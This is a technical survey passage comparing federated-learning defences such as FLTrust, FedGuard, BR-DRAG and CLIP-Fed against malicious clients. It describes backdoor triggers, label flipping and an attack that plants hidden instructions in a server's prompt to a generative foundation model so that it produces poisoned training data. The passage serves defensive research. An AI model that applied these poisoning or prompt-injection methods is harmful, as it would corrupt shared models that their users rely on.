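Malicious clients can pull Robust-FL's reference away from the seed because the server keeps rebuilding it from new global models. A server can avoid this by building the reference once and not updating it. An early example is the detector that Li, Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2020, which the server trains before the first round and then applies unchanged. Across three datasets and three kinds of attack, its F1 score for separating honest from malicious clients was between 0.87 and 1.00, and the two lowest scores were for backdoors. In the tests of general sabotage, 30 or 50 of the 100 clients in each round were malicious.

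Those tests gave the detector ideal data, because the "public" examples came from the test sets of the same benchmarks the clients trained on. For MNIST, that means 10,000 images. Li and colleagues, who proposed Robust-FL, object that a server can rarely get so much clean data.

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reference fixed but needs far less data. Before the first round, the server makes 100 copies of each of a handful of clean images and trains 100 "shadow" models on them, some honestly and some with simulated attacks. It picks one honest shadow model as the reference. For every other shadow model, it measures how much its predictions on the clean images differ from the reference's. It then trains a classifier to tell honest models from malicious ones by these differences.

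When federated training begins, the server sends the clean images to all clients, who must add the copies to their own training data. An honest client's model should then become confident about these images, like the reference model, while most attacks reduce that confidence. In each round, the server runs every client's model on the images and uses the classifier to decide which models to keep. Very few images are needed because they only serve to check whether a client trained as instructed and don't have to represent the whole task. For the same reason, the global model does not need a clean start. An honest client should be able to learn a handful of heavily repeated images in the first round, even from random weights.

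Jiang and colleagues set the seed at 0.01% of each dataset. That is seven images for MNIST and about five for GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes, so most classes had no clean example at all. They made 90% of 30 clients malicious, with seven kinds of attack in every round, and gave the clients strongly non-IID data:

| Accuracy on non-IID data | MNIST | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 97.28% | 99.18% |
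| FedGuard | 92.93% | 87.27% |
| Rejection by loss on clean data | 9.55% | 86.66% |
| FLTrust | 27.42% | 0.33% |

FLTrust used the same few images to compute a new reference in every round, so this directly compares a fixed reference with a recomputed one. However, the comparison puts FLTrust at a disadvantage, because Cao and colleagues designed it for about a hundred clean examples. On the traffic signs, FedGuard was also barely better than the much simpler rule of rejecting the updates that do worst on the server's clean examples, although that rule had the advantage of being given the number of malicious clients.

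FedGuard did well against small perturbations. In a separate ten-round test on MNIST with one honest client and seven malicious ones that each used a different attack, it never accepted a malicious model. In all ten rounds, FLTrust accepted the client that added small amounts of noise.

Malicious clients receive the clean images too, which is the weak point. One of them could train faithfully on those images, keep its model confident about them, and poison only the rest of its data. Jiang and colleagues did not design any of their seven attacks to exploit this. Their classifier also learns from simulations of known attacks, so it may miss a new one. FedGuard also requires all honest clients to train on data chosen by the server, while Robust-FL requires nothing unusual of them.

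### A clean start compared with continued use of clean data

In an experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, a good first model was not enough by itself to prevent a backdoor. Their server trained an image model to 97.5% accuracy on 40,000 clean sketches, then let ten clients update only its last layer for 50 rounds. Under plain averaging, the backdoor reached an attack success rate of 21.9% with three malicious clients and 31.3% with five. With five, the rate was still rising at the end, having gained four percentage points in the last ten rounds, while clean accuracy had fallen by only about half a point. When the server kept 1,000 of the clean images and used them in every round through FLTrust, the success rates fell to 1.8% and 4.0%, respectively.

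The plain-averaging runs had no filter, so they do not test Robust-FL. But they show that even a model trained on thousands more clean examples than Robust-FL's seed does not stay clean without protection in later rounds.

In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) started from a random model rather than one trained on the server's data, because they feared overfitting to that data. Their server held 900 images that only roughly matched the clients' data. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits in 45 classes, the images were characters generated in a cursive font. For CIFAR-10, they were photographs from another collection that lacked one of the ten classes. The best model they could train on the server's images alone reached about 22% accuracy on either task. They instead used the 900 images in every round.

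With 60% of the clients malicious, half of them flipping signs and half flipping labels, a server that used its images only to filter updates reached 2.2% accuracy on the more strongly non-IID version of EMNIST, no better than guessing among 45 classes. When the server also trained the global model on those images after each round, accuracy with the same filter reached up to 77%. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from about 12% to at most 45% on the more strongly non-IID version and from about 10% to at most 54% on the other.

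The model could therefore recover from a random start as long as clean data kept correcting it. But Mai and colleagues did not run the attack from the model they discarded, which had 22% accuracy. That is too low for a useful classifier, but it is about ten times better than chance on a 45-class task, and it might have been enough for the filter to favour honest clients in the first round.

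## Recomputing the reference from clean data in every round

A server that keeps its clean data may not need a clean starting model. It can train the current global model briefly on that data, however bad the model is, and use the direction in which the weights move as a new reference that doesn't depend on any earlier one. In the one-number example, honest data favoured +10, and malicious clients passed the length test by returning −0.5 instead of −1. Starting from zero, a server with clean data would get a positive update from its own training, so it could recognise the malicious clients by their negative updates, however small. This would still work after the weight had fallen to −6.3, because training on clean data would still increase it.

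In FLTrust, by Cao and colleagues, training starts from random weights. In every round, the server recomputes the reference from its clean root dataset, which usually has 100 examples.

### How FLTrust combines updates

While the clients train, the server trains its own copy of the global model on the root dataset, with the same step size and number of steps. The resulting change is the reference direction $g_0$. The server computes the cosine $c_k$ between each client's update $g_k$ and $g_0$, and replaces negative values with zero to get a trust score:

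$$TS_k = \max(0, c_k)$$

It then rescales every update to the length of its own:

$$\bar g_k = \frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_k\rVert}\,g_k$$

Finally, it averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, and adds the result to the global model, multiplied by a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$g = \frac{\sum_k TS_k\,\bar g_k}{\sum_k TS_k}$$

If every score is zero, this formula divides by zero. Perifanis and Pavlidis added a rule that in that case the server applies $g_0$ instead.

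Suppose a model has two weights, $\alpha$ is 1, and the server's own update is $(2, 0)$. Three clients respond:

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Honest B | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Malicious | (−30, 40) | −0.6 | 0 | (−1.2, 1.6) |

The weighted average is $(0.6\times(1.2, 1.6) + 0.8\times(1.6, -1.2))/1.4$, or about (1.43, 0). Plain averaging would have given (−8.7, 14.5).

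The malicious client can get a positive score by sending (30, −40), which has a cosine of 0.6. The combined update is then (1.36, −0.48), so the attack moves the model sideways but does not reverse it. In general, the component of the combined update along $g_0$ has length $\lVert g_0\rVert\sum_k TS_k^2/\sum_k TS_k$, which is positive as long as any client has a positive score. But a network with 100,000 weights has 99,999 directions at right angles to $g_0$, and an attacker can still push the model along them.

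Cao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on non-IID MNIST. The table gives the share of test images the final model misclassified. In the enlarged backdoor attack, malicious clients multiply their updates by the number of clients. Cao and colleagues optimised the tailored attack against FLTrust.

| Version | No attack | Label flipping | Enlarged backdoor | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
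| FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Negative scores kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Server's update added to the average | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The last row is surprising because only the server's update is certain to be honest. Cao and colleagues explain that the root dataset is small and may be unrepresentative, yet its update would enter the average with the maximum score of 1 and reduce the influence of honest clients. FLTrust therefore uses the root data only to score and rescale the clients' updates. Training on the root data alone gave an error rate of 0.21.

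### Why direction can work from a random start

When an untrained network gives all ten classes equal probability, the error vectors for a true and a false label have the same length but point in different directions. Each has −0.9 at its label and 0.1 elsewhere. For an image of a three, the inner product of the errors for the labels "three" and "six" is

$$2\times(-0.9)(0.1) + 8\times(0.1)^2 = -0.1$$

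Each error has a squared length of 0.9, so the cosine between them is −0.1/0.9, or −1/9. The last layer's gradient for one image is the error times the image's features, which do not depend on the label, so the two gradients also have a cosine of −1/9. FLTrust would give this a trust score of zero.

The result also holds for a whole client under idealised conditions. If the client and the server both have equal numbers of each digit, and the average features of the ten digits are all equally far apart, the last-layer gradient of a client that flips every label $i$ to $9-i$ has a cosine of −1/9 with the server's. An honest client's gradient would have a cosine of 1.

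But the flipped client is only just below the cut-off, and real updates are noisy. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, the server and each client take a single step per round, on a random batch of 32 or 64 examples. A batch of 32 contains about three images of each digit on average, but by chance it may contain six of one and none of another. As an extreme case, suppose that the untrained network extracts the same features from every image. The last-layer gradient then depends only on how many times each label occurs in the batch, and the cosine between two honest batches averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/3, which is three times the distance between −1/9 and the cut-off. About half the honest clients would score zero, and about half the malicious ones would score above zero. Real features differ between images, so honest clients should do better than this, but the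 first few references are still likely to be poor.

Systematic errors are also possible. If an attacker swaps the labels of two classes whose features in the network are similar, such as cats and dogs, the resulting gradient may still have a positive cosine with the server's.

The signal gets stronger as the model learns. When the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly, the cosine between the errors for a true and a false label is about −0.71. Until then, FLTrust has an advantage over Robust-FL in that a wrongly accepted client does not become part of the next reference. Such a client can affect that reference only by changing the model the server trains from.

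### What the convergence theorem establishes

Cao and colleagues state a theorem that would settle the question of the starting model. Let $w^*$ be the best possible model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for any number of malicious clients, they bound the distance from the global model to $w^*$ after $t$ rounds by

$$\lVert w^t - w^*\rVert \le (1-\rho)^t\,\lVert w^0 - w^*\rVert + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

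The starting model appears only in $(1-\rho)^t\lVert w^0 - w^*\rVert$, which shrinks by a constant factor each round if $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. If $\rho$ were 0.01, 1,000 rounds would reduce the starting error to about 0.004% of its original size. The remainder, $12\alpha\Delta_1/\rho$, is a floor that more training cannot remove. It depends on the root dataset:

$$\Delta_1 = \sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{2\left(d\ln 6 + \ln\frac{3}{\delta}\right)}{|D_0|}}$$

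Here $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples, $d$ is the number of weights in the model, and $\sigma_1$ measures how much the gradients of single examples vary at $w^*$. On this reading, a random start only makes training take longer, and final accuracy depends on the clean data.

The floor is very high for a neural network, though. With 100,000 weights and 100 root examples, $\Delta_1$ is about $60\sigma_1$. Reducing it to $\sigma_1$ would take roughly 360,000 examples, six times the size of the MNIST training set. The theorem also assumes that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution, and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. A neural network's loss does not have this shape.

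There is also a problem in the proof. The theorem defines

$$\rho = 1 - \left(\sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $L$ are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss and $\Delta_2$ is another sampling error. The bound shrinks only if the sum in brackets is below 1. But the proof sets $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, which makes $2\alpha L$ equal to $\mu/L$. If $\mu/L$ is 0.1, the square root is 0.999 and the sum is at least 1.099, so the term for the starting error grows by about 10% per round. The sum exceeds 1 for every possible $\mu$ and $L$. Changing the learning rate does not help. For a general $\alpha$, the square root becomes $\sqrt{1-\alpha\mu+\alpha^2L^2}$, which is never less than $1-\alpha\mu/2$, and adding $2\alpha L$ always brings the total above 1.

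FLTrust's theorem does not guarantee that the starting error shrinks, because an early step in the proof allows the combined update to differ from the server's by up to twice the length of the server's update. An update pointing in the opposite direction would satisfy this limit. FLTrust's zero scores rule out such an update, but the proof makes no real use of them, so the case for FLTrust rests on experiments.

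### How FLTrust performed

Cao and colleagues ran most tests with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 root examples drawn from the same distribution as the clients' combined data. The attackers knew the server's rule and every client's data and updates. On non-IID CIFAR-10, plain averaging had an error rate of 0.16 without an attack and up to 0.90 under five attacks, including the tailored one. FLTrust had an error rate of 0.18 without an attack and between 0.18 and 0.20 under the same five attacks. Across six datasets, FLTrust's error rate under attacks on overall accuracy was at most 0.04 higher than that of plain averaging without an attack, and the enlarged backdoor succeeded on at most 3% of targeted inputs.

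FLTrust can also work when most clients are malicious, because a client's trust score does not depend on how many others agree with it. On non-IID MNIST, Cao and colleagues report that with up to 90% malicious clients, FLTrust's error rates are close to those of averaging without an attack. Under the tailored attack, they report that it tolerates a smaller share of malicious clients on some datasets, such as up to 60% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on a set of smartphone motion data.

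Results from a more recent method that relies on a trusted set similarly suggest that a few clean examples can guide training even when they are far too few to train a good model. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026), an image classifier trained on 100 trusted images alone reached at most 28.7% accuracy. With the same 100 images and federated training in which 60% of the clients flipped their labels, it reached 89.4%. The clients' data were IID.

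Zhang and colleagues tested FLTrust more broadly, in a benchmark of 17 defences and 15 attacks, although malicious clients were always in the minority. Against attacks on overall accuracy, FLTrust had the highest average accuracy, at 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. The next best defence, which filters out outliers along the direction in which updates vary most, reached 83.3% and 69.8%. FLTrust's lead was largest on non-IID data. When the malicious share on MNIST rose from 10% to 48%, FLTrust's accuracy fell by only about 1%, compared with about 35% for Krum.

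Against backdoors and other targeted attacks, FLTrust had the lowest average attack success rate on MNIST, at 18.8%, but its rate on CIFAR-10 was 46.3%, compared with 57.9% for plain averaging and 8.6% for Multi-Krum. Cao and colleagues found a rate of only 2% for their backdoor on CIFAR-10, probably because the attacks differed. Their backdoor depended on greatly enlarged updates, which rescaling neutralises, whereas several backdoors in the benchmark did not enlarge the updates. Malicious clients typically put the trigger on 20 of the 64 images in a batch and trained normally on the other 44, so much of their update would have pointed in the same direction as the server's and earned a positive score.

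### Correcting updates instead of weighting them

FLTrust ignores every update that is more than 90 degrees from the reference, and on non-IID data some of these come from honest clients. BR-DRAG, the method in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, keeps all the updates but turns them towards the reference. The server rescales each one as in FLTrust and blends it with $g_0$:

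$$v_k = (1-\lambda_k)\,\bar g_k + \lambda_k\,g_0, \qquad \lambda_k = \beta(1-c_k)$$

It then takes a plain average of the results. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction and was 0.5 in the experiments with attacks. At that value, the server keeps an update with a cosine of 1 unchanged and replaces one with a cosine of −1 by $g_0$. Each corrected update has a component along $g_0$ that is $(1+c_k^2)/2$ times the length of $g_0$, so the component is at least half that length even for a malicious client. In the three-client example, the malicious update (−30, 40) becomes (1.36, 0.32), and the average is (1.45, 0.17).

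This makes the result depend more heavily on the root data, something Cao and colleagues deliberately avoided. BR-DRAG's experiments used 3,000 root examples by default, 30 times as many as FLTrust's.

BR-DRAG also has a convergence theorem, which does not require a convex loss and allows any share of malicious clients. However, it assumes that honest updates point, on average, in the reference's direction in every round, including the uncertain first ones. This held throughout training in measurements on CIFAR-100. The theorem's conditions on $\beta$ also involve the share of malicious clients and the direction of their updates, neither of which the server knows. Its error bound has no term for the size of the root dataset, so it cannot be used to determine how much clean data is enough.

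In experiments with 40 clients, 30% of them malicious, BR-DRAG was 13.4% more accurate than FLTrust in one sign-flipping test on CIFAR-10 and 9.8% more accurate in another with a different degree of non-IID data. It also continued to learn with 60% malicious clients. Another test replaced the correction with FLTrust's trust scores and left everything else unchanged to isolate the correction's effect, and accuracy fell. But this version divides by the number of clients instead of the sum of the scores, so it takes shorter steps than the real FLTrust. In the three-client example, it would move the model by 0.67 instead of 1.43. Some of BR-DRAG's measured advantage may therefore come from longer steps.

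### Using a separate reference for each group

A single reference may suit none of the clients well if their data fall into distinct groups. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) divides the clients into groups with similar data and gives each group its own intermediate server and root dataset. Each intermediate server runs FLTrust within its group, and a central server combines the results, using plain averaging in the simplest version.

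Rassou and Gonzalez tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients in ten groups, each with a different most common class. Under an attack designed to defeat Krum, accuracy rose from 32.1% with FLTrust to 48.4%. Under an attack designed to defeat the median and similar rules, it rose from 32.6% to 51.7%. Under label flipping, it fell from 52.8% to 50.0%. They suggest that a group of only ten clients is less able to tolerate a few malicious updates that get high scores.

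FoggyTrust had ten times as much clean data as FLTrust in the comparison, because each of its ten groups had 100 root examples. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the ten groups on MNIST, FoggyTrust's accuracy without an attack was 78.8%, compared with 95.2% for FLTrust with 100 examples. The additional data may therefore explain as much of FoggyTrust's gains on CIFAR-10 as the grouping does.

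Rassou and Gonzalez also ran tests on photographs from wildlife cameras in three African habitats, with ten clients per habitat. The attack on the median reduced FLTrust's accuracy from 63.8% to 43.0%, while FoggyTrust's fell only from 64.6% to 60.3%. Undefended averaging did better than both, with and without attacks, although these runs lasted only 200 rounds. They think changes in light, weather and camera position made even clients in the same habitat too different for reliable trust scores.

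Rassou and Gonzalez also did not reproduce the CIFAR-10 accuracy that Cao and colleagues reported for FLTrust. They built on an official implementation and used the same type of network, but FLTrust reached only 53.3% accuracy without an attack, compared with 82% (an error rate of 0.18) in the original experiments. They suspect that the original experiments used an undisclosed preprocessing step or starting model. If Cao and colleagues did start from a partly trained network, contrary to their published algorithm, their CIFAR-10 results would not show that FLTrust can begin from random weights. Their MNIST results are less doubtful because Rassou and Gonzalez obtained similar accuracy, between 92% and 95% with and without attacks.

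## Starting from a large pretrained model

A server can also start from a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of other data, and many such models are free to download. Perifanis and Pavlidis describe a typical path in practice, in which a developer takes a network pretrained on public images or text, adapts it to the task with whatever data is at hand, and uses federated learning only for the data that cannot leave its owners' devices. By then the model already works and the clients have little to change. *FedLWS* (2025), which tests a way of adjusting the global model's weights after each round, reports that a pretrained network needs only minimal adjustment, so updates are smaller.

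If honest updates are short and alike, a harmful one should stand out, and the choice of a first reference should matter less. Good evidence shows that pretraining makes honest updates more alike, but the claim that this helps a server catch attackers is mostly an inference.

### Pretraining and non-IID data

In the early study *Where to Begin?*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues at Meta trained image classifiers and language models on four federated datasets, starting from either random or pretrained weights. Pretraining raised accuracy by up to 40%. It also greatly narrowed the gap between IID and non-IID data, and let clients train for longer between rounds without lowering final accuracy.

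To see why, Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the clients' updates differed in each round, using a quantity called gradient diversity:

$$\frac{\sum_k \lVert g_k\rVert^2}{\big\lVert\sum_k g_k\big\rVert^2}$$

For ten client updates of equal length, the measure of their diversity is 1 if they are all at right angles to one another and 0.1 if they are identical. On non-IID CIFAR-10, it was much lower when training started from a pretrained model than from random weights, where the updates were almost at right angles and so had little in common.

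Jhunjhunwala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Initialization Matters*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and included ordinary centralised training:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, non-IID data | 63.6% | 77.3% |
| Federated, IID data | 75.6% | 79.7% |
| Centralised | 79.6% | 81.7% |

They explain the pattern with a small network that sorts images into two classes, +1 and −1. Each image has a patch of noise and a patch with the signal, which is a vector $\mu$ in class +1 and $-\mu$ in class −1. Half the network's filters (sets of weights that respond to a pattern) count towards class +1 and the other half towards class −1. A +1 filter is aligned if its starting weights respond to $\mu$, and misaligned if they respond to $-\mu$.

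Training turns a +1 filter towards $\mu$ whether it starts aligned or misaligned, but the filter learns the signal only from images whose signal activates it. Images of class +1 activate an aligned filter and keep activating it as it improves. Images of class −1 activate a misaligned filter, and each step on them turns it towards $\mu$ until they no longer activate it. After that, the filter can learn the signal only from images of class +1, so a client that has none makes no further progress, however many steps it takes.

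Let $h$ be the share of all images that belong to the rarer class on their own client. It is 1/2 if every client has equal numbers of both classes and 0 if each client has only one class. Over $\tau$ local steps, the signal in an aligned filter grows at least in proportion to $\tau$, and in a misaligned filter at least in proportion to $1 + h(\tau - 1)$. With 100 steps and one class per client, that is 100 against 1. If a share $a$ of the filters start out aligned, and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, the upper bound on the network's test error falls as the following factor rises:

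$$a + (1-a)\left(h + \frac{1-h}{\tau}\right)$$

Pretraining on a similar signal aligns the filters in advance. When every filter is aligned, the factor is 1 and how the data is divided among clients makes no difference. When half are aligned, the factor is about 0.75 for balanced clients and 0.51 for clients with one class each.

In a larger network, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues counted a filter as misaligned if its output changed sign for most inputs between the start and end of training. On CIFAR-10, 12.6% of filters were misaligned when training started from a pretrained model and 25.5% when it started from random weights. On a harder image dataset, the figures were 15.0% and 35.7%. The measure probably overstates the benefit of pretraining somewhat, because a network that changes little during training will have few sign changes whether or not its filters were well aligned.

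### From agreement to detection

Neither of these comparisons included malicious clients, but simple geometry suggests why closer agreement between honest updates should help a server detect attackers. Suppose 20 honest clients send updates of length 1, and the server knows their average. If the updates are all at right angles, each is 0.97 from the average, and one more such update, reversed by a malicious client, is 1.02 away. Real updates vary in length, so no filter could rely on such a small gap. If any two honest updates instead have a cosine of 0.5, the honest updates are 0.69 from the average and the reversed one is 1.59 away. *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes a defence for non-IID data, similarly argues that existing defences fail because clients' gradients become less similar as their data diverge, and attackers can exploit the difference to pass as honest.

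A pretrained network may still need training before it is usable. A downloaded image model has usually been trained on different classes, so the server replaces its output layer with a random one. After this replacement, the network used by Perifanis and Pavlidis classified 6% of sketches correctly, less than the 10% expected from guessing. Training it for one pass over 40,000 clean sketches raised its accuracy to about 96%. Nguyen and colleagues also found that one of their networks had a higher initial loss on CIFAR-10 with pretrained weights than with random ones.

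The argument about swapped labels at a random start applies here too, because it requires only random output weights. Until the server had trained the output layer, pretraining would therefore not help Robust-FL's first test, which measures only length, detect a client that swaps labels in pairs. Pretraining could help a test of direction more, because the pretrained layers already separate the classes and honest gradients should agree better.

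A direct test of the link would run the same filter from a random and a pretrained start and count how many malicious clients it caught. There seems to be no published test of this kind. The closest is by Park, Pranav and colleagues (2024), in *FedBaF*, who measured lost accuracy instead. In their heaviest attack, half the clients shuffled their labels at random and trained for five times as many passes as the others, while the server used plain averaging. The table shows the fall in accuracy compared with a run without attackers:

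| Fall in accuracy | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 11.8% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 38.2% | 17.5% |
| Weather photographs, IID | 32.4% | 14.6% |
| Weather photographs, non-IID | 21.9% | 18.4% |

Pretraining roughly halved the damage in three of the four settings and helped only a little in the fourth. The server did not filter any updates, so the benefit came from the pretrained model being harder to damage, not from easier detection.

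Two other experiments are consistent with this but do not compare starting points. In *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), clients fine-tuned the pretrained language model RoBERTa-large while the server discarded the highest and lowest values it received and averaged the rest. The worst attacks reduced accuracy by about 1% on one task and 7–8% on two others, although the server had no outside reference data. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025), a backdoor attack that began in the first round prevented the model from converging on CIFAR-10. The experimenters therefore trained the model for 200 rounds before launching the attack, which let them measure the backdoor but meant that the test did not cover the early rounds.

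### A backdoor in a model that already worked

The sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, from October 2026, shows how a backdoor can get into a model that already works well, even though the ten non-IID clients could train only the last layer, which holds 1.3% of the weights. Each malicious client put a small white pattern on 20% of its training images and relabelled them as doughnuts. The table gives the attack success rate after 50 rounds and the malicious clients' combined weight in the average:

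| Malicious clients | Success, plain averaging | Success, FLTrust | Weight, plain averaging | Weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| 30% | 21.9% | 1.8% | 34.3% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 26.6% |
| 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 100% | 100% |

Starting from a clean model therefore did not remove the need for a reference in later rounds. The reference was easy to provide here, because the server had trained the model on clean data and only had to keep 1,000 of the images. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences at 30% and 50% are large.

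FLTrust limited the backdoor without identifying the attackers. Every client received a positive trust score in every round, so the server never excluded anyone. With 30% malicious clients, honest clients had an average score of 0.42 and malicious ones 0.22, which roughly halved the attackers' weight. The backdoor's success rate fell by much more than half, and Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute part of this to FLTrust's rescaling of updates. With 50% malicious clients, the success rate was still rising slowly at the end, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds.

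When all ten clients were malicious, FLTrust gave almost no protection because the server could only shift weight from one attacker to another. Four fifths of their images were clean, so their updates still pointed partly in the same direction as the server's and received positive scores.

In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as doughnuts. Under plain averaging, three malicious clients holding 64% of all the circles caused the model to misclassify 12.6% of test circles as doughnuts, while five holding only 21% had no measurable effect. The share of the attacked class that malicious clients held was therefore a better guide to the danger than the number of malicious clients. FLTrust reduced the 12.6% error rate to 0.8%.

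Freezing most of the network probably helped the defender. The clients could not train the earlier layers to detect the pattern, so the backdoor could use only the traces of it that the existing features already captured. That may explain why the attack succeeded only about half the time even when every client took part.

An attacker can get around this limit by choosing a trigger that suits the frozen network. *ShadowFPT* (2026) describes such an attack on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The clients leave CLIP unchanged and train only a short prompt that accompanies its input. An arbitrary trigger succeeded 21% of the time on average across the tested defences. When the attacker optimised the trigger on CLIP's features in advance and then planted it during federated training, the average rose to 90%, and the rate under FLTrust was about 92.5%. An attacker can study a public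 pretrained model before the first round, but not a freshly drawn random one.

### Using the pretrained model in every round

A server without clean data can use the pretrained model itself as a continuing reference. In FedBaF, the method Park and colleagues propose, the global model starts from random weights. In each round, the server averages the clients' models as usual to get $w'_{t+1}$ and then mixes in the pretrained weights $w_{\text{pre}}$:

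$$w_{t+1} = \frac{w'_{t+1} + \alpha_t\tau_t\, w_{\text{pre}}}{1 + \alpha_t\tau_t}, \qquad \tau_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{t+1}}\left\lVert \frac{w'_{t+1}}{\lVert w'_{t+1}\rVert} - \frac{w_t}{\lVert w_t\rVert}\right\rVert$$

The norm in $\tau_t$ measures how sharply the clients turned the model in that round, and the square root reduces the pretrained model's influence over time. The server draws $\alpha_t$ at random in every round, scaled so that $\alpha_t\tau_t$ is between 1 and 2 in the first round. Pretrained weights therefore make up between half and two thirds of the first global model. If the clients turned the model just as sharply in the hundredth round, the pretrained share would be between 9% and 17%.

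FedBaF only pulls the clients' average back towards $w_{\text{pre}}$, without evaluating or rejecting any client. In the one-number example, where honest data favoured +10, suppose the pretrained weight is 9 and malicious clients have brought the first average to −0.5. The mixing step would produce a global model between 4.25 and 5.83, so the next round would start much closer to the honest optimum. But the clients' average keeps at least a third of the weight in the first round, so a malicious client can compensate by sending a larger update. The server also excludes the output layer from the mixing if the pretrained model has different classes, even though label flipping shows most clearly in that layer.

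Under the heaviest attack, FedBaF's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 6.0% with IID data and 16.5% with non-IID data, slightly less than when training started from an ordinary pretrained model. On the weather photographs, it fell by 4.9% with IID data but by 25% with non-IID data, more than either alternative. FedBaF was still the most accurate in that non-IID test because its accuracy without an attack was much higher. Park and colleagues did not test it against backdoors with a trigger or against greatly enlarged updates.

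They mainly wanted to keep the pretrained model secret from the clients. They argue that the random $\alpha_t$ prevents clients from calculating $w_{\text{pre}}$ even if all clients collude, but this is wrong. In each round, $w_{\text{pre}}$ lies on the line through $w'_{t+1}$ and $w_{t+1}$, and colluding clients know both points. Two rounds normally give two different lines, which cross at $w_{\text{pre}}$.

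CLIP-Fed, described in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses the pretrained model CLIP to correct the global model's behaviour rather than its weights. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the class names. Before the first round, the server uses a generative model to produce images from descriptions such as "a frog partially obscured by leaves". It then adds noise to these images at the spatial frequencies that visible triggers disturb most.

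In each round, the server groups the clients' models by similarity and averages only the models in a group that includes at least half the clients. It then trains the averaged model on the generated images in two steps. The first moves the model's features for each image toward CLIP's features for the same class and away from those for other classes. The second trains the model to predict the correct label and to match CLIP's probabilities for all the classes. Both steps should weaken the association between a trigger and the attacker's chosen class, provided that CLIP itself does not react to the trigger.

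Gai and colleagues tested this with 100 clients on non-IID data. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 against a backdoor with a fixed trigger. FLAME is an earlier defence that also groups similar models and then adds noise to the average.

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 78.9% | 96.1% |
| FLTrust | 73.5% | 84.8% |
| FLAME | 70.8% | 3.6% |
| CLIP-Fed | 81.5% | 2.8% |

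FLTrust did far worse here than in the sketch experiment, where clients could change only the last layer. CLIP-Fed had the lowest success rate, but FLAME came close without a pretrained model, so the grouping step may account for most of the protection. When Gai and colleagues removed only the first CLIP step, the rate rose to 6.3%, and when they removed only the second, it rose to 7.4%. They did not report a run without both. CLIP's contribution is clearer in accuracy, where CLIP-Fed beat FLAME by nearly 11 points, and in tests with more attackers. With 40% malicious clients on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 4.9% of the time against CLIP-Fed and 10.6% against FLAME.

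The grouping step still needs an honest majority, and it was tested with at most 40% malicious clients. CIFAR-10 is also a favourable case because its classes are everyday objects, such as cats and lorries, that CLIP can recognise by itself. A hospital training a model to read unusual scans could expect less help from CLIP.

### When the pretrained model is compromised

The main objection to this approach is that the pretrained model may itself contain a backdoor. Every client would then inherit it in the first round, and a filter for malicious clients would not detect it, because all the clients might be honest.

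Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, measured this danger in a system that starts from a large generative model. The server prompts the model to generate 10,000 synthetic examples, trains the first global model on them, and sends the result to the clients. After each round, it uses the same examples to transfer what the clients have learned into a new global model. The attacker adds hidden instructions to the server's prompt, so that a fifth of the examples outside the target class carry a trigger and a false label. The attacker does nothing after that, and all the clients train on clean data.

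On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, when all clients used the same type of network, the backdoor succeeded 82% to 96% of the time and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. On news articles, it succeeded 71% to 79% of the time. When the server picked a few clients from a larger pool in each round, a conventional attack by a malicious client succeeded less than 10% of the time on images, because the server seldom picked the attacker.

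Li, Wu and Wang then tried seven existing defences. In the image tests, the attack's success rate was always at least 79% under Krum, and no defence brought it below 43%. On news articles, the lowest rate under any defence was about 38%. Most of the defences look for unusual updates, but these updates came from honest clients. Removing neurons that clean data did not activate was more effective than most, but still left rates above 60% on images.

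The best reply to the objection, based on the same experiments, is that a compromised source is more dangerous as a continuing reference than as a starting point. When Li, Wu and Wang poisoned only the examples for the initial training, the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 started high but gradually fell to about 10% as clean training largely overwrote it, compared with 2% for a system that had never been attacked. When they poisoned only the examples used in later rounds, the rate reached 80% after 40 rounds.

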